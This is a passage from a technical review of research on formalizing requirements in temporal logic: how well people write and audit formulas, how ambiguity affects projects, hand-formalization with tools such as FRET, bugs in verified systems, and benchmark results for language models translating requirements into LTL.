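which requires a moment when the light is on and after which it stays off. A light that flashes five times before going off for good satisfies this, because the fifth flash is such a moment. The correct formula, ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red), also keeps the light off beforehand. Both mistakes make the specification too weak, so a proof about a faulty light would succeed.

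Some of the answers marked wrong were reasonable readings of an unclear sentence. For example, "Blue will turn on" could mean that the blue light is on at some point, or that it changes from off to on. The researchers found 18 such answers among the 285 from the first group of students. Counting all of them as correct would lower the error rate from 47% to about 41%, so most of the errors were in the logic. The paper also makes a logical error when it calls a common wrong answer, (G red) U ¬red, unsatisfiable, meaning that no behaviour could meet it. Any behaviour in which the red light is off at the first step meets it, because "until" does not require its first half to hold once its second half is true.

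"Until" also caused trouble for people reading formulas. About half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 who thought aloud overlooked that p U q requires q to happen eventually. *Eventually, Understanding*, a set of lecture slides by Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) on a teaching tool based on these misconceptions, gives the example of "no cookie until the homework is done". A child who never does the homework and never gets a cookie has arguably kept the rule, but violates the formula ¬cookie U homeworkDone. According to the slides, some people also think the ban on cookies must end as soon as the homework is finished, but LTL allows it to continue.

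The research group later tested other audiences. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues mostly examined a variant of LTL for behaviours that end. The variant uses the same symbols as ordinary LTL, but some formulas have different meanings. In ordinary LTL, G (X red) requires the red light to be on at every step after the first. In the variant, no behaviour can satisfy this formula, because the last step has no next step.

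Writing formulas was the hardest task for every group. Two classes on a specialist course got 21% and 25% of their formulas wrong, and participants at a research symposium on finite-trace logics got 34% wrong. Undergraduates new to temporal logic got 66% wrong after reading a textbook chapter, and 63% wrong on harder questions after a lecture. The symposium figure may slightly understate the researchers' ability, because they had no lecture beforehand and fewer than half claimed to know the finite-trace variant. Teaching seems to help, since one of the specialist classes had earlier got 92% of its answers about ordinary LTL right.

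Engineers at work can usually run a formula through a checker, which most participants in these studies could not or were not supposed to do. A checker might have shown them the flashing light, but it shows nothing unusual if the design contains the same mistake as the formula, which is likely when one person writes both.

### Judging a finished specification

People who struggle to write a formula might still recognize a wrong one, and many researchers assume they can. Siu, Leahy and Mann's *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023) found 25 papers that describe temporal-logic specifications as interpretable, transparent or explainable to humans. None of the papers had tested the claim on anyone other than their own authors.

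Siu and colleagues ran such a test with 62 adults from the general public and formal-methods research groups. Each participant saw 30 pairs of a map and an STL specification for a simple game of capture the flag, in which the blue player had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding stationary red players. Participants judged whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win. They could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed blue to lose.

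The simplified specification F atFlag ∧ F atHome ∧ G ¬nearRed shows why this is hard. It seems to require the player to fetch the flag, come home and keep away from red. But a player who starts at home has already satisfied F atHome, and can walk to the flag and stay there. A valid version would need F (atFlag ∧ F atHome), which puts the return after the visit to the flag. Someone who imagines one sensible plan and checks that it wins will approve either version.

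On average, participants judged 45% of the cases correctly. Half of the specifications were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer. More often than not, they were right about valid specifications and wrong about those that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

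The format of the specifications made no significant difference to participants' accuracy, even though they tended to prefer the English version afterwards. They saw some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English text with every symbol translated, and some as decision trees. The length and nesting of the formulas made no significant difference either, but all the formulas were short (17 to 49 symbols).

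People more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28), and scores varied widely among the 13 people who rated themselves as familiar. Those 13 were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The others were only slightly more confident when they were right, so a project manager could not have used the reviewers' confidence to decide which verdicts needed a second look.

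A follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tested whether people do better if they have to work through examples. It used a similar game, with ten specifications per person and only two possible answers, valid or invalid. Before answering "valid", one group had to draw three paths that satisfied the specification and won the game. Before answering "invalid", they had to draw one that satisfied it and lost. A second group did the same, but software rejected any path that broke the specification. A control group answered without drawing paths.

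| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing paths | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups scored above the 50% expected from guessing, but they did not differ significantly from one another. Each group had fewer than 20 people, so the results are compatible with feedback making people somewhat worse or as much as 15 percentage points better. The overall score of 65% does not show progress since the first experiment, because guessing correctly is easier with two options than with three. Hurley and colleagues excluded eight people who had evidently given up.

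The paths help explain the weak effect. When nobody checked the paths, 34% broke the specification they were supposed to satisfy. When a specification was invalid, people who wrongly judged it valid were more likely to have drawn paths that satisfied it. They understood the constraints well enough to produce three good examples, then concluded that all the other paths would be good too. One participant took a more promising approach: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged."

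### Plans that rely on people to audit formulas

These results are a problem for proposals in which AI systems write a formal specification and people audit it, such as level 5 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale. The auditor's most important job is to catch a specification that permits a disaster, and participants were worst at catching that kind of error. Translating the formulas into English, an obvious remedy, had no clear benefit in the one experiment that tried it.

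Adding auditors helps only if they make different mistakes. If each of three auditors catches 60% of the bad formulas and their misses are independent, only 0.4³, or about 6%, of the bad formulas get past all three. But if all three overlook the same thing, such as the difference between F atFlag ∧ F atHome and F (atFlag ∧ F atHome), the third auditor adds little. The bias towards approval and the shared misreadings of "until" suggest that auditors' misses are unlikely to be independent.

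Professional auditors would probably do better than these participants, most of whom had never used temporal logic and spent only one session on the task. They would have more time, more at stake and better tools. But their specifications would be much longer, and they would have no simple definition of winning to judge them against. Siu and colleagues decline to predict how people would perform in real validation.

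The more useful lesson may be what to show an auditor. Hurley and colleagues suggest having software search for edge cases, meaning behaviours that meet the specification but may violate the intent, and show them to people. For the capture-the-flag formula, it might show a player standing at the flag until the game ends. Siu and colleagues similarly suggest asking people which of several specifications is valid, so that they can't simply approve the only one offered. Neither experiment tested these ideas, and the search for edge cases depends on the software finding the right behaviour among many uninteresting ones.

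### How much harm ambiguity does

If practitioners cannot agree on what "if" means, we would expect ambiguous documents to cause projects to fail. *Ambiguity in Natural Language Software Requirements* (de Bruijn and Dekkers, 2010) looked for this effect in a Dutch data-processing system that had taken about 21 person-years to build. The project was cancelled after an independent test team found more than 100 blocking issues, and the contractor believed that ambiguous requirements had caused many of them.

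In a study by De Bruijn and Dekkers, three experienced engineers who did not know the project wrote down their interpretations of 102 of its 279 requirements, and these differed for 66 of them. De Bruijn and Dekkers then traced the causes of 40 of the project's most serious issues. Five of these looked likely to involve ambiguity, but only one did. The requirement was that batch programs finish "within a reasonable time frame", and the testers thought the programs took too long. Speeding them up took about 550 hours, or 2% of the project's 30,000-hour budget overrun.

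The contractor knew from the start that the document was unclear and held workshops with the customer to go through it. These took 180 hours, a modest amount of work that was also due to ambiguity. The project's records do not show how much of the remaining overrun came from confusion that the developers cleared up before anyone reported an issue.

The same data make missing requirements look more important. De Bruijn and Dekkers attributed 5 of the 40 issues to a missing requirement and 27 to incorrect implementation, because the contractor had accepted those 27 as bugs. But they inspected 13 of the 27 and found no corresponding requirement for 9. At least 14 of the 40 issues therefore concerned something the document did not cover. Some of the 9 were suggestions for improving the design, so they may not all represent lost intentions.

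Research also suggests that individual features of wording have a limited effect. The requirement "the valve shall be closed" uses the passive voice and leaves open who or what should close it. Femmer and colleagues tested such sentences by having 15 students draw domain models, which are diagrams of the people and things in a system and the relations between them. Frattini, Fischbach and colleagues (2024), in *Replications, Revisions, and Reanalyses*, combined three studies of the passive voice and found that it made such models slightly less complete. *A Second Look at the Impact of Passive Voice Requirements* (2024) reanalyses the original experiment instead of adding new participants, so there is less evidence than the number of publications suggests. A relation missing from a diagram also need not cause a failure, because a programmer may well know what closes the valve.

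### How people repair ambiguity, and when they cannot

An older experiment shows that a document with many ambiguities can still lead to a mostly correct specification. In *An Empirical Investigation of the Defect Detection Capabilities of Requirements Specification Languages*, Kamsties, von Knethen and colleagues had student teams turn a prose description of the Tamagotchi, an electronic toy pet, into models in various specification languages. The description contained 38 known ambiguities and 13 known gaps that a careful reader could detect without expert knowledge. Teams in Kaiserslautern could send questions to the requirements author, who played the customer.

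The Kaiserslautern teams reported 39% of the gaps on average, but only 14% of the ambiguities, which only partly supports the common claim that formalizing a text exposes its defects. Their finished models still contained the intended meaning for 72% of the ambiguities, mostly because the students had picked the right reading without asking. Interviews afterwards revealed that they had often not realized there was a choice. Berry (2007), in *Ambiguity in NL Requirements Documents*, calls this subconscious disambiguation, in which the reader believes that the first interpretation to come to mind is the only one.

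Correct guesses of this kind depend on context. The students could use the rest of the document and their general knowledge of how a toy should behave. In the interviews staged by Ferrari and colleagues, the analyst also interpreted some ambiguous remarks correctly. But correct and incorrect guesses feel the same to the person making them, and the Kaiserslautern teams silently misread about 20% of the ambiguities. Kamsties and colleagues warn that such guesses are more likely to be wrong in more complex systems.

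Conversation is the other means of repair, and a scheduling accident gave some evidence of its value. University holidays differed, so the teams in Munich had no time to send questions and wait for answers. They misread 37% of the ambiguities, almost twice the share in Kaiserslautern. For each ambiguity that a Kaiserslautern team resolved by asking, at least one Munich team found the answer without help, but more teams guessed wrong when they could not ask.

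This comparison involves three teams at each site, and the sites also used different specification languages. The paper reports a significant difference but prints a p-value of 0.495, which would not be significant. This is probably a misprint for 0.0495, the value a common approximation gives for these data. With only three teams per site, however, an exact two-sided version of the test cannot give a p-value below 0.1, even when every team at one site does better than every team at the other, as happened here. The result is plausible, but the experiment needs repeating with more teams.

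People also have to suspect that a sentence is unclear before they ask about it. In the Dutch project everyone distrusted the document, so they discussed it. De Bruijn and Dekkers speculate that ambiguity would do more harm if people considered the document good and were less inclined to question it, or if organizational or political barriers made it hard to talk.

Writers can try to remove the ambiguity beforehand, but this takes time and can make a requirement too strong. De Bruijn and Dekkers rewrote five ambiguous requirements in about half a day, not counting any check with the customer that the new wording expressed the right reading. The average length rose from 25 words to 46. The reviewers then agreed on the meaning of four. Making the fifth precise would have meant prescribing a particular solution, which the customer had not asked for.

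Repair is least likely when the person who wrote the requirement has left, when a contract separates the customer from the developers, or when software translates a whole file without asking any questions. A translator in any of these situations is in much the same position as the Munich teams. Formalization then makes a wrong guess harder to find. The requirement "if the system detects an error, an error message shall be shown" leaves open what should happen when the error goes away. The formula G (error ↔ message) gives a definite answer, and a later reader who sees only the formula has no sign that somebody had to choose it.

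## Projects that formalized requirements by hand

The people in these experiments worked on short texts, usually in a single session. Engineers who formalize the requirements of a real system have months, better tools and colleagues who know what the system is for. In 1998 Steve Easterbrook, Robyn Lutz and colleagues described three NASA case studies on software that protects spacecraft from faults. In an approach they called lightweight, they applied formal methods early, while the requirements were still changing, and reported the problems they found to the projects. They concluded that the benefits outweighed the effort of maintaining both prose and formal versions. Another NASA pilot project formalized part of a planned change that would add satellite navigation to the Space Shuttle's software, and also found many problems in the requirements.

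### A flight guidance system

The avionics company Rockwell Collins ran a more thorough project with NASA and the University of Minnesota. A flight guidance system compares an aircraft's position, speed and attitude with the desired ones and computes steering commands for the pilot or autopilot. *Proving the Shalls* (Miller, Tribble and colleagues, 2006) describes the team's work on the part that decides which modes are active. The team wrote its requirements as English "shall" sentences and built a formal model of its behaviour, about 160 pages long. They then translated all 281 requirements into temporal logic by hand and checked them against the model with a model checker, a program that searches every state a model can reach.

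Building the model took several weeks. Translating each requirement took a few minutes, and the computer checked all 281 in less than an hour. The paper reports "numerous errors" in both the requirements and the model, but gives neither a total nor a count for each.

One of its examples shows why a split would be hard to define. The requirement was that pressing the heading switch should select Heading Select mode if that mode was off. The checker found two exceptions. Another event at the same moment could override the switch, and the system has two identical sides, the inactive one of which ignores the switch. The researchers kept the model and narrowed the requirement to the active side and to moments without a higher-priority event, so the original requirement counted as too strong. But a model checker shows only that a requirement and a model disagree. If the researchers had instead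 changed the model so that the switch always worked, the same discrepancy would have counted as a model error.

The new wording also raised the question of which events have priority. The model read all its inputs at once, so the 21 relevant inputs could change in more than two million combinations in a single step. Some of these combinations drove the model into an unsafe state, which simulation had not revealed. The researchers ranked the events by priority, and engineers reviewed the ranking.

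Checking requirements against a model cannot reveal a need that both omit. Miller and colleagues partly got around this by trying to prove a general rule, that everything the pilot does should have some visible effect. The proof failed for the switch that controls the guidance cues on the pilot's display, because the system ignored the switch when the cues were on and the aircraft was flying too fast. A rule like this can expose a missing requirement even if nobody thought of the particular case.

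Some of the improvement came before any checking, because the researchers often revised the English sentences while building the model. Some sentences were wrong, but more often they needed reorganizing. The system was a realistic example, not a product in service, and the researchers had used it in earlier studies. With an unfamiliar system, they would probably have had more questions that only a customer could answer.

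### From prose to a formula with FRET

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets people write requirements in a restricted form of English, FRETISH, and generates the formulas automatically. A FRETISH sentence has fields for the scope, condition, component, timing and response. *FRET Tutorial* (Pressburger, 2022) presents these fields as questions about when the requirement applies, what triggers it, which part of the system must comply, how soon the response must follow and what that part must achieve. The possible answers combine into 160 patterns, and FRET has a formula for each.

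Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues (2020), in *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges*, used FRET on a public set of aerospace requirements, which researchers have since used to test language models. One requirement concerns an autopilot's roll hold mode, which keeps the aircraft at a chosen bank angle called the reference. If the aircraft is banked more than 30 degrees "at the time of roll hold mode engagement", the autopilot must set the reference to 30 degrees in the same direction. The researchers wrote three versions. With "steep" for a bank of more than 30 degrees and "ref30" for the required reference, they are:

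1. If steep & engagement, Autopilot shall immediately satisfy ref30.
2. Autopilot shall always satisfy (steep & engagement) → ref30.
3. In rollHold mode, Autopilot shall immediately satisfy steep → ref30.

In FRETISH, "if" introduces a trigger, so version 1 requires the response only at the step where the condition becomes true. Version 2 requires it at every step where the condition holds. Version 3 applies only at the first step of each period in roll hold mode.

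Whether the difference matters depends on the variable "engagement". If it is true only at the step when the mode comes on, all three versions are equivalent. If it stays true for as long as the mode is on, they disagree about these two behaviours:

| Version | Autopilot sets ref30 on engagement, then changes it while the bank is still steep | Bank passes 30° only after engagement, and autopilot keeps its smaller reference |
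|---|---|---|
| 1 | allowed | forbidden |
| 2 | forbidden | forbidden |
| 3 | allowed | allowed |

The English sentence mentions only the time of engagement, so version 3 fits it best. FRET's formula for this pattern is

H ((rollHold ∧ (first ∨ Y ¬rollHold)) → (steep → ref30)).

H means "at every step so far", Y means "at the previous step", and "first" is true only at the first step of the run. The formula therefore applies whenever the mode is on and was not on at the previous step.

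FRET's simulator helped the researchers notice the problem with version 1. In the simulator, a user sets the variables at each step and sees whether the requirement still holds. The researchers were therefore judging a concrete case, as Hurley and colleagues, after the capture-the-flag experiments, suggested auditors should do. But they judged it against their own understanding of the sentence, which might not match that of the engineers who wrote it.

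FRETISH looks so much like English that it can mislead. Pressburger starts from a requirement that an autopilot maintain altitude whenever the pilot has selected altitude hold. The FRETISH sentence "If altitude_hold_selected the altitude_hold_autopilot shall always satisfy maintain_altitude" resembles this requirement, but it means that once the pilot has selected altitude hold, the autopilot must maintain altitude from then on, even if the pilot switches it off to land. The condition has to go inside the response, so that the autopilot shall always satisfy "if altitude hold is selected, then maintain altitude".

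FRET can also check whether any system could satisfy a whole set of requirements. In another of the Lockheed Martin problems, the autopilot must go from a transition state to standby when the pilot is in control. It must also go from the same state to normal operation when the system is supported and its sensor data are good. If all these conditions hold at once, no autopilot can satisfy both requirements. As with the hospital lift, people have to decide which requirement takes precedence.

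### Questions for the engineers

The clearest record of such decisions comes from a project on an aircraft engine's software controller, described in *FRETting about Requirements* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2021). An industrial partner gave the team 14 English requirements and 20 outline test cases. The team met the partner's scientists for an hour each month over ten months, with extra meetings when necessary, and ended up with 42 requirements, of which 14 followed the originals closely and 28 were more detailed.

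According to one of the originals, the controller must meet its control objectives under sensor faults while tracking pilot commands. The first FRETISH version was "if ((sensorfaults) & (trackingPilotCommands)) Controller shall satisfy (controlObjectives)". This has an exact logical form, but its three terms are as vague as the phrases they replaced. Clarifying this requirement and others meant settling questions such as these:

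| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What counts as a sensor fault? | A reading more than R% away from its nominal value, or no reading at all |
| Which control objectives matter? | Only the three that the text had given as examples |
| What does "tracking pilot commands" mean? | Thrust is at V1, and the pilot's input calls for V2 |
| When does the duty begin and end? | It begins when the gap between reference and observed values exceeds a limit E, and ends when the gap falls below a limit e |
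| Do the test cases use V1 and A1 for different things? | No, both mean the initial thrust |
| When the controller changes mode because of a possible engine stall, does the cause matter? | Yes, the requirements should distinguish the pilot's input from external factors |

The test cases answered the first question, but Farrell and colleagues report that much of the detail came from discussions and was not in any existing document. They also corrected their own misreadings of the text through these discussions. One of the partner's scientists said FRET was useful because "it forces you to think about the actual meaning".

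FRET doesn't force people to answer every question, however. The timing field is optional, and FRET assumes "eventually" if it is left blank. The researchers left it blank in all 14 of their first versions. One of these requires the controller to respect limits such as the maximum shaft speed. With "eventually", the shaft could exceed its maximum speed as long as it later slowed down. The 28 detailed requirements have explicit timing, but a less careful team could have kept the default.

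The partner checked the detailed requirements for errors and omissions, but at least one mistake seems to have remained. The condition for tracking pilot commands includes pilotInput → setThrust = V2. This implication also holds when the pilot gives no input, because pilotInput is then false, but other requirements were supposed to cover that case.

Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2025), in *Adventures in FRET and Specification*, compare the engine project with three others. For a lung ventilator, they expressed 121 of 142 requirements in FRETISH. For a robotic arm that grasps spent rocket stages, they turned the requirements into monitors, programs that watch a system while it runs. Tests in simulation and on the physical arm then revealed bugs in the requirements that formalization alone had not exposed.

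### Bugs in verified systems

A project that completes its proofs still relies on its specification and assumptions. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) report finding 16 bugs in three such projects, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, after searching for more than eight months. Each project is a program that runs on several computers and keeps copies of the same data consistent.

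| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Shim layer (code linking the verified parts to the network, disk and operating system) | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

All 11 bugs in the shim layer arose because it did not behave as the proofs assumed. Chapar's proof, for example, assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. If an old update arrived a second time, it could overwrite a newer one, so a user might see a reply but not the request it answered. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the domain assumptions (D) were false, as they were in the Warsaw accident.

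One of the specification bugs was an omission. A network may deliver a client's request twice, so IronFleet discards duplicates, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines of code, and the proof still succeeded. The developers replied that they had known about the gap and that their definition of correctness did not cover it. The gap counts as a missing requirement only if users expect each request to take effect once, and Fonseca and colleagues think they generally do.

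The other was a translation error in an example program for Chapar. A check was meant to confirm that a photo was available once a post announced it, but it tested the post instead, so it could never fail.

Thirteen of the 16 bugs therefore concerned the specification or the assumptions about the surrounding software. The absence of protocol bugs is strong evidence that verification worked on the parts it covered, since Fonseca and colleagues found many such bugs in mature unverified systems. But the three systems were research prototypes, and 16 bugs are too few for reliable percentages. The count of two specification bugs may also be too low, because a crash is easier to notice than a requirement nobody has thought of.

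The seven-line change suggests a general way to look for weak specifications. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that automatically disables parts of a program and checks whether the proof still succeeds. If it does, either the disabled code was unnecessary or the specification omits something the code was meant to ensure. The tool can find a missing requirement only if a programmer has already handled it in the code.

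### Systems without a coherent specification

All these projects assumed that their systems had a specification to find. Mike Dodds, a principal scientist at the formal methods consultancy Galois, disputes this for most software. His essay *Specifications Don't Exist* (2025) argues that, outside a few fields, there is reason to believe nobody can write a precise and coherent specification.

The exceptions are "naturally formalizable" systems, such as compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels (the small central programs of some operating systems). A compiler, for example, must produce machine code that behaves as the original program requires, and mathematicians can define the behavior of both. According to Dodds, a useful specification is mathematically simple, is easy to reason about, has a clear boundary, has the agreement of designers and users, and changes little as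 the system evolves. When such a specification exists, he considers verification expensive but not difficult.

When Dodds asks clients for a specification, they usually have something else, such as two slides or 7,000 pages of requirements. If he finds that the system departs from the document, they may reply that it doesn't matter or that they changed that part six months ago. If he asks whether the system should allow some behaviour, they often have not thought about it.

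Dodds's main case is PDF. The format has a well-maintained official standard, but many files in circulation depart from it. Users tend to blame the PDF reader when a file doesn't open, so every reader tries to repair faulty files, each in a slightly different way. In a large collection, he writes, most files are neither clearly good nor clearly bad. Galois spent several years formalizing the format, and the resulting specification describes neither what real readers do nor what Galois thinks they should do.

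Parsers are on Dodds's list of exceptions, and a PDF reader has to parse files, so the lack of agreement is a bigger obstacle here than the mathematics. One company could specify a reader that rejects every faulty file, but its customers would probably switch to a different reader. The client conversations support a weaker conclusion, because people who have not thought about a situation may still be able to decide once somebody asks, as the engine scientists did. Dodds's evidence is also limited to one specialist's experience and includes no counts.

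Researchers do not agree on what a specification is. At a 2025 seminar described in Schloss Dagstuhl's *Specification Engineering*, some participants used the word for a particular kind of document, while others would have applied it to almost anything produced during development, even the code.

### Whether partial specifications are enough

An engineer can avoid much of this difficulty by specifying only the properties that matter most. For example, proving that no file can make a PDF reader corrupt memory doesn't require deciding how the reader should display a faulty file. Dodds accepts this kind of specification and gives the example of the programming language Rust, whose compiler rules out memory errors in ordinary programs without any description of what the programs are for. He also recommends test cases, which specify one situation each and are useful immediately.

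There is some evidence that partial specifications find serious faults. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) describes modelling the changed parts of a distributed system in detail and the rest roughly. This exposed six severe bugs, and the system's developers adopted the fixes. The newsletter article *What if the spec doesn't match the code?* argues that an abstract specification is worth writing even if nobody keeps it consistent with the program. Brooker (2026) proposes developing specifications gradually, alongside the software, and having people resolve conflicts between requirements.

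These examples show that partial specifications are useful, but whether they are sufficient depends on who chooses the properties. IronFleet's developers proved the properties they considered essential and left out one that users might have included. *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, by Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, points out that formal specifications are rarely complete and that the one for Raft, the protocol Verdi uses, is incomplete. Partial specifications work best when people can describe the failure in advance, such as a flight guidance system having no active mode. They help less when the danger comes from an event nobody has considered, or when the property depends on a vague term such as "harm".

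### Formalization as a source of questions

Dodds calls it a cliché of his field that writing the specification uncovers most of the bugs. The engine project offers some support for this. Its researchers had not yet verified anything when they published, so all the improvements came from writing and discussing requirements. In the flight guidance project, writing the model improved the English requirements, but only the model checker revealed the unsafe combinations of inputs. The checker supplied a counterexample, and people still had to decide what the aircraft should do.

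Neither project had a comparison group. Ten months of meetings about engine requirements might have uncovered many of the same gaps without FRET. Formalization also gives people opportunities to ask questions, but they can guess instead, as the students in the Tamagotchi experiment often did, or leave an optional field blank.

Published cases probably make formalizing requirements by hand look better than it is. Mavridou and colleagues include developers of FRET, and Miller and colleagues tested translation software that members of their own team had written. Farrell and colleagues came from outside the FRET team, but they had help from one of its members and from a partner who already knew other formal tools. Teams that give up after a few weeks rarely write a paper about it. Dodds's account of the PDF project is unusual because it describes a specification that fell short.

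The cases still show that automatic translation could hide gaps in the requirements. A program could turn the 14 original engine requirements into formulas without any meetings, but the requirements do not define a sensor fault or give the limits E and e. An engineer can see that something is missing if the program leaves "sensorfaults" undefined, but nobody has a reason to ask about the term if the program supplies a plausible definition.

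## How accurately language models translate requirements into logic

Researchers usually measure how well a language model translates requirements by giving it requirements that experts have already formalized and counting how many of its formulas mean the same as the experts'. Models do well on short, explicit sentences. Requirements from real projects are harder, largely because some of their meaning is in other documents or in engineers' heads.

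### Requirements for a satellite

*Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most detailed tests. It used a 38-page document containing 79 requirements for software that makes a satellite search for the Sun and turn towards it when its orientation is unknown, to restore solar power. Experts in aerospace and formal methods formalized the requirements independently and then discussed their differences. They could express 76 in LTL, while the other three were general descriptions of the software's architecture, with no behaviour over time to check.

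The simplest method was a bare prompt for a formula. Two existing tools, NL2LTL and nl2spec, give the model more guidance, and nl2spec has it build the formula in stages. The researchers' tool, AeroReq2LTL, adds a project dictionary and a set of sentence templates. The table shows the results with OpenAI's GPT-4o, including two versions of AeroReq2LTL, each with one component removed.

| Method | Correct (of 76) | Wrong | Share correct |
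|---|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | 27 | 49 | 36% |
| NL2LTL | 37 | 39 | 49% |
| nl2spec | 46 | 30 | 61% |
| AeroReq2LTL without templates | 41 | 35 | 54% |
| AeroReq2LTL without dictionary | 53 | 23 | 70% |
| AeroReq2LTL | 67 | 9 | 88% |

AeroReq2LTL first extracts the requirement from the document, along with the interface tables that list each module's signals. The language model then rewrites the requirement as a template sentence with fields for mode, condition, component, timing and action. Finally, fixed rules turn that sentence into LTL, so the model never writes a formula. The templates resemble FRETISH, except that the timing field is compulsory.

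Without the dictionary, the model broke technical phrases into meaningless pieces or chose a plausible but wrong variable, such as flagSPS instead of flagSP. Without the templates, it left out preconditions and misplaced or omitted operators such as "next", and it did worse than nl2spec, which had no dictionary.

To build the dictionary, programs extracted 427 requirements and 635 terms from eight earlier software packages for the same family of satellites. Aerospace engineers then checked and corrected the links between terms and program variables, which required knowledge of the system as well as English. For example, one requirement refers to the satellite rotating at less than 0.15 degrees per second on every axis for 44.8 seconds, which the software represents by a single counter, dwCount. A mistake in such an entry would affect every formula that uses it. The paper gives this condition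 as dwCount > 44.8 in the text but as dwCount ≤ 44.8 in a diagram.

Another requirement concerns the signal from BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system. If the signal is unavailable for more than 12.8 seconds in inertial navigation mode, the navigation computer must initiate an immediate transition to the star tracker. With simplified names, AeroReq2LTL's formula is

G ((inertialMode ∧ noSignal ∧ timer > 12.8) → starTracker).

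A tool that works from the sentence alone, such as nl2spec, typically produces

G ((a ∧ b) → F c),

where a stands for the whole phrase about the lost signal, b for the mode and c for the transition. "Immediate" has become "eventually", so the formula is too weak: a satellite that switches a week later satisfies it. The 12.8-second threshold has also disappeared. Somebody must connect a to the software before checking anything, and if they connect it to the signal flag alone, the formula will demand a switch after every momentary loss of signal.

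AeroReq2LTL's formula relies on the software's timer because LTL cannot count seconds. If the timer runs slow, the formula may hold even though the satellite has waited 20 seconds. The timer's accuracy is a domain assumption that someone has to check separately.

The 88% also leaves out the three architectural descriptions. AeroReq2LTL wrote formulas for those too, so an engineer would receive 79 formulas, 12 of them wrong, with nothing to mark the wrong ones. Ma and colleagues passed the 67 correct formulas to a verification tool, which confirmed that the software satisfied 63. They could identify the correct formulas only because experts had already written the answers. They note that a complete aerospace system often has more than 1,000 behavioural requirements. At the same error rate, about 120 in every 1,000 formulas would be wrong.

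### Results from newer models

The satellite test used three old models, GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, the last of which was released in 2024. With all three, the method affected the results more than the choice of model did. GPT-3.5 produced 12 correct formulas with bare prompts and 59 with AeroReq2LTL, while DeepSeek-V3 produced 15 and 64.

An earlier tool from the same research group, Req2LTL, gave similar results. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, tested it on 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems. GPT-4o translated 49 correctly (44%) from a bare prompt and 99 (88%) with Req2LTL. The tool has the model break each sentence into a tree of nested parts, then uses fixed rules to assemble the formula. Even with a bare prompt, GPT-4o found 98.5% of the basic terms, so most of its mistakes were in combining them. A dictionary can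 still help, because finding the phrase "BeiDou signal is unavailable" is easier than knowing which variable represents it. The researchers excluded requirements with explicit time limits, such as a response within 5 seconds, because LTL cannot express them.

In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) tested more recent models without any special tool. They took 15 requirements from seven public documents, showed six models two worked examples each, and collected five independent answers per requirement from each model, for a total of 450 formulas. They judged each formula by hand.

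| Model | Correct at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B | 69% |
| GPT 5-mini | 63% |

With five attempts, the share of requirements with at least one correct formula rose to between 87% and 93%, but someone would have to identify the correct formula.

About 40% of the wrong formulas came from just two requirements. One allows an operator to override a system manually except during two conditions, called EMCON and HERO. GPT 5-mini's answer, with readable names, was

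G ((automaticMode ∧ ¬emcon ∧ ¬hero) → X overrideAllowed).

This requires the override to be available when neither condition holds, but it doesn't forbid the override when either does. The missing part is G ((emcon ∨ hero) → ¬overrideAllowed). Under the other troublesome requirement, only the person who started a call can talk, and the others can only listen. Many formulas covered the speaker or the listeners, but not both.

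These scores are much higher than the 36% and 44% that GPT-4o achieved on satellite requirements with bare prompts. Newer models are surely better at this task, but comparing the scores doesn't show by how much, because the models in the newer study could choose their own terms and the 15 requirements were probably easier. The requirements can matter more than the tool. *A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements with Large Language Models* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2025) reports that Req2Spec, an older language-processing tool, correctly formalized 71% of 222 automotive requirements at Bosch.

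The most recent model in these experiments is GPT-5.4, and developers have since released stronger ones. Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, tested it on a logic that extends LTL with statements about what a group of agents can bring about, such as "the drone can guarantee that it will return to base". GPT-5.4 translated 69% of 218 sentences correctly without examples and 86% with a few. A much smaller open model, trained on 765 examples of the task, reached 84%. A current model could read the satellite's whole requirements document, including the interface tables, and might work out many of the dictionary entries itself, but none of these experiments tested that.

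### The Lockheed Martin problems

The public aerospace requirements that Mavridou and colleagues formalized with FRET allow a direct comparison with human work. In *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*, Wang, Farrell and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 58 requirements from nine of the ten problems, along with the matching program code. The model translated them into assertions, which are conditions that a checker tests at particular points in a program. Of the 58 translations, 46 (79%) were logically equivalent to the human version. The human team had formalized only 54 of the requirements, and the model matched 85% of those. The paper also reports that the checker verified 46.5% of the requirements, but this figure does not measure translation accuracy.

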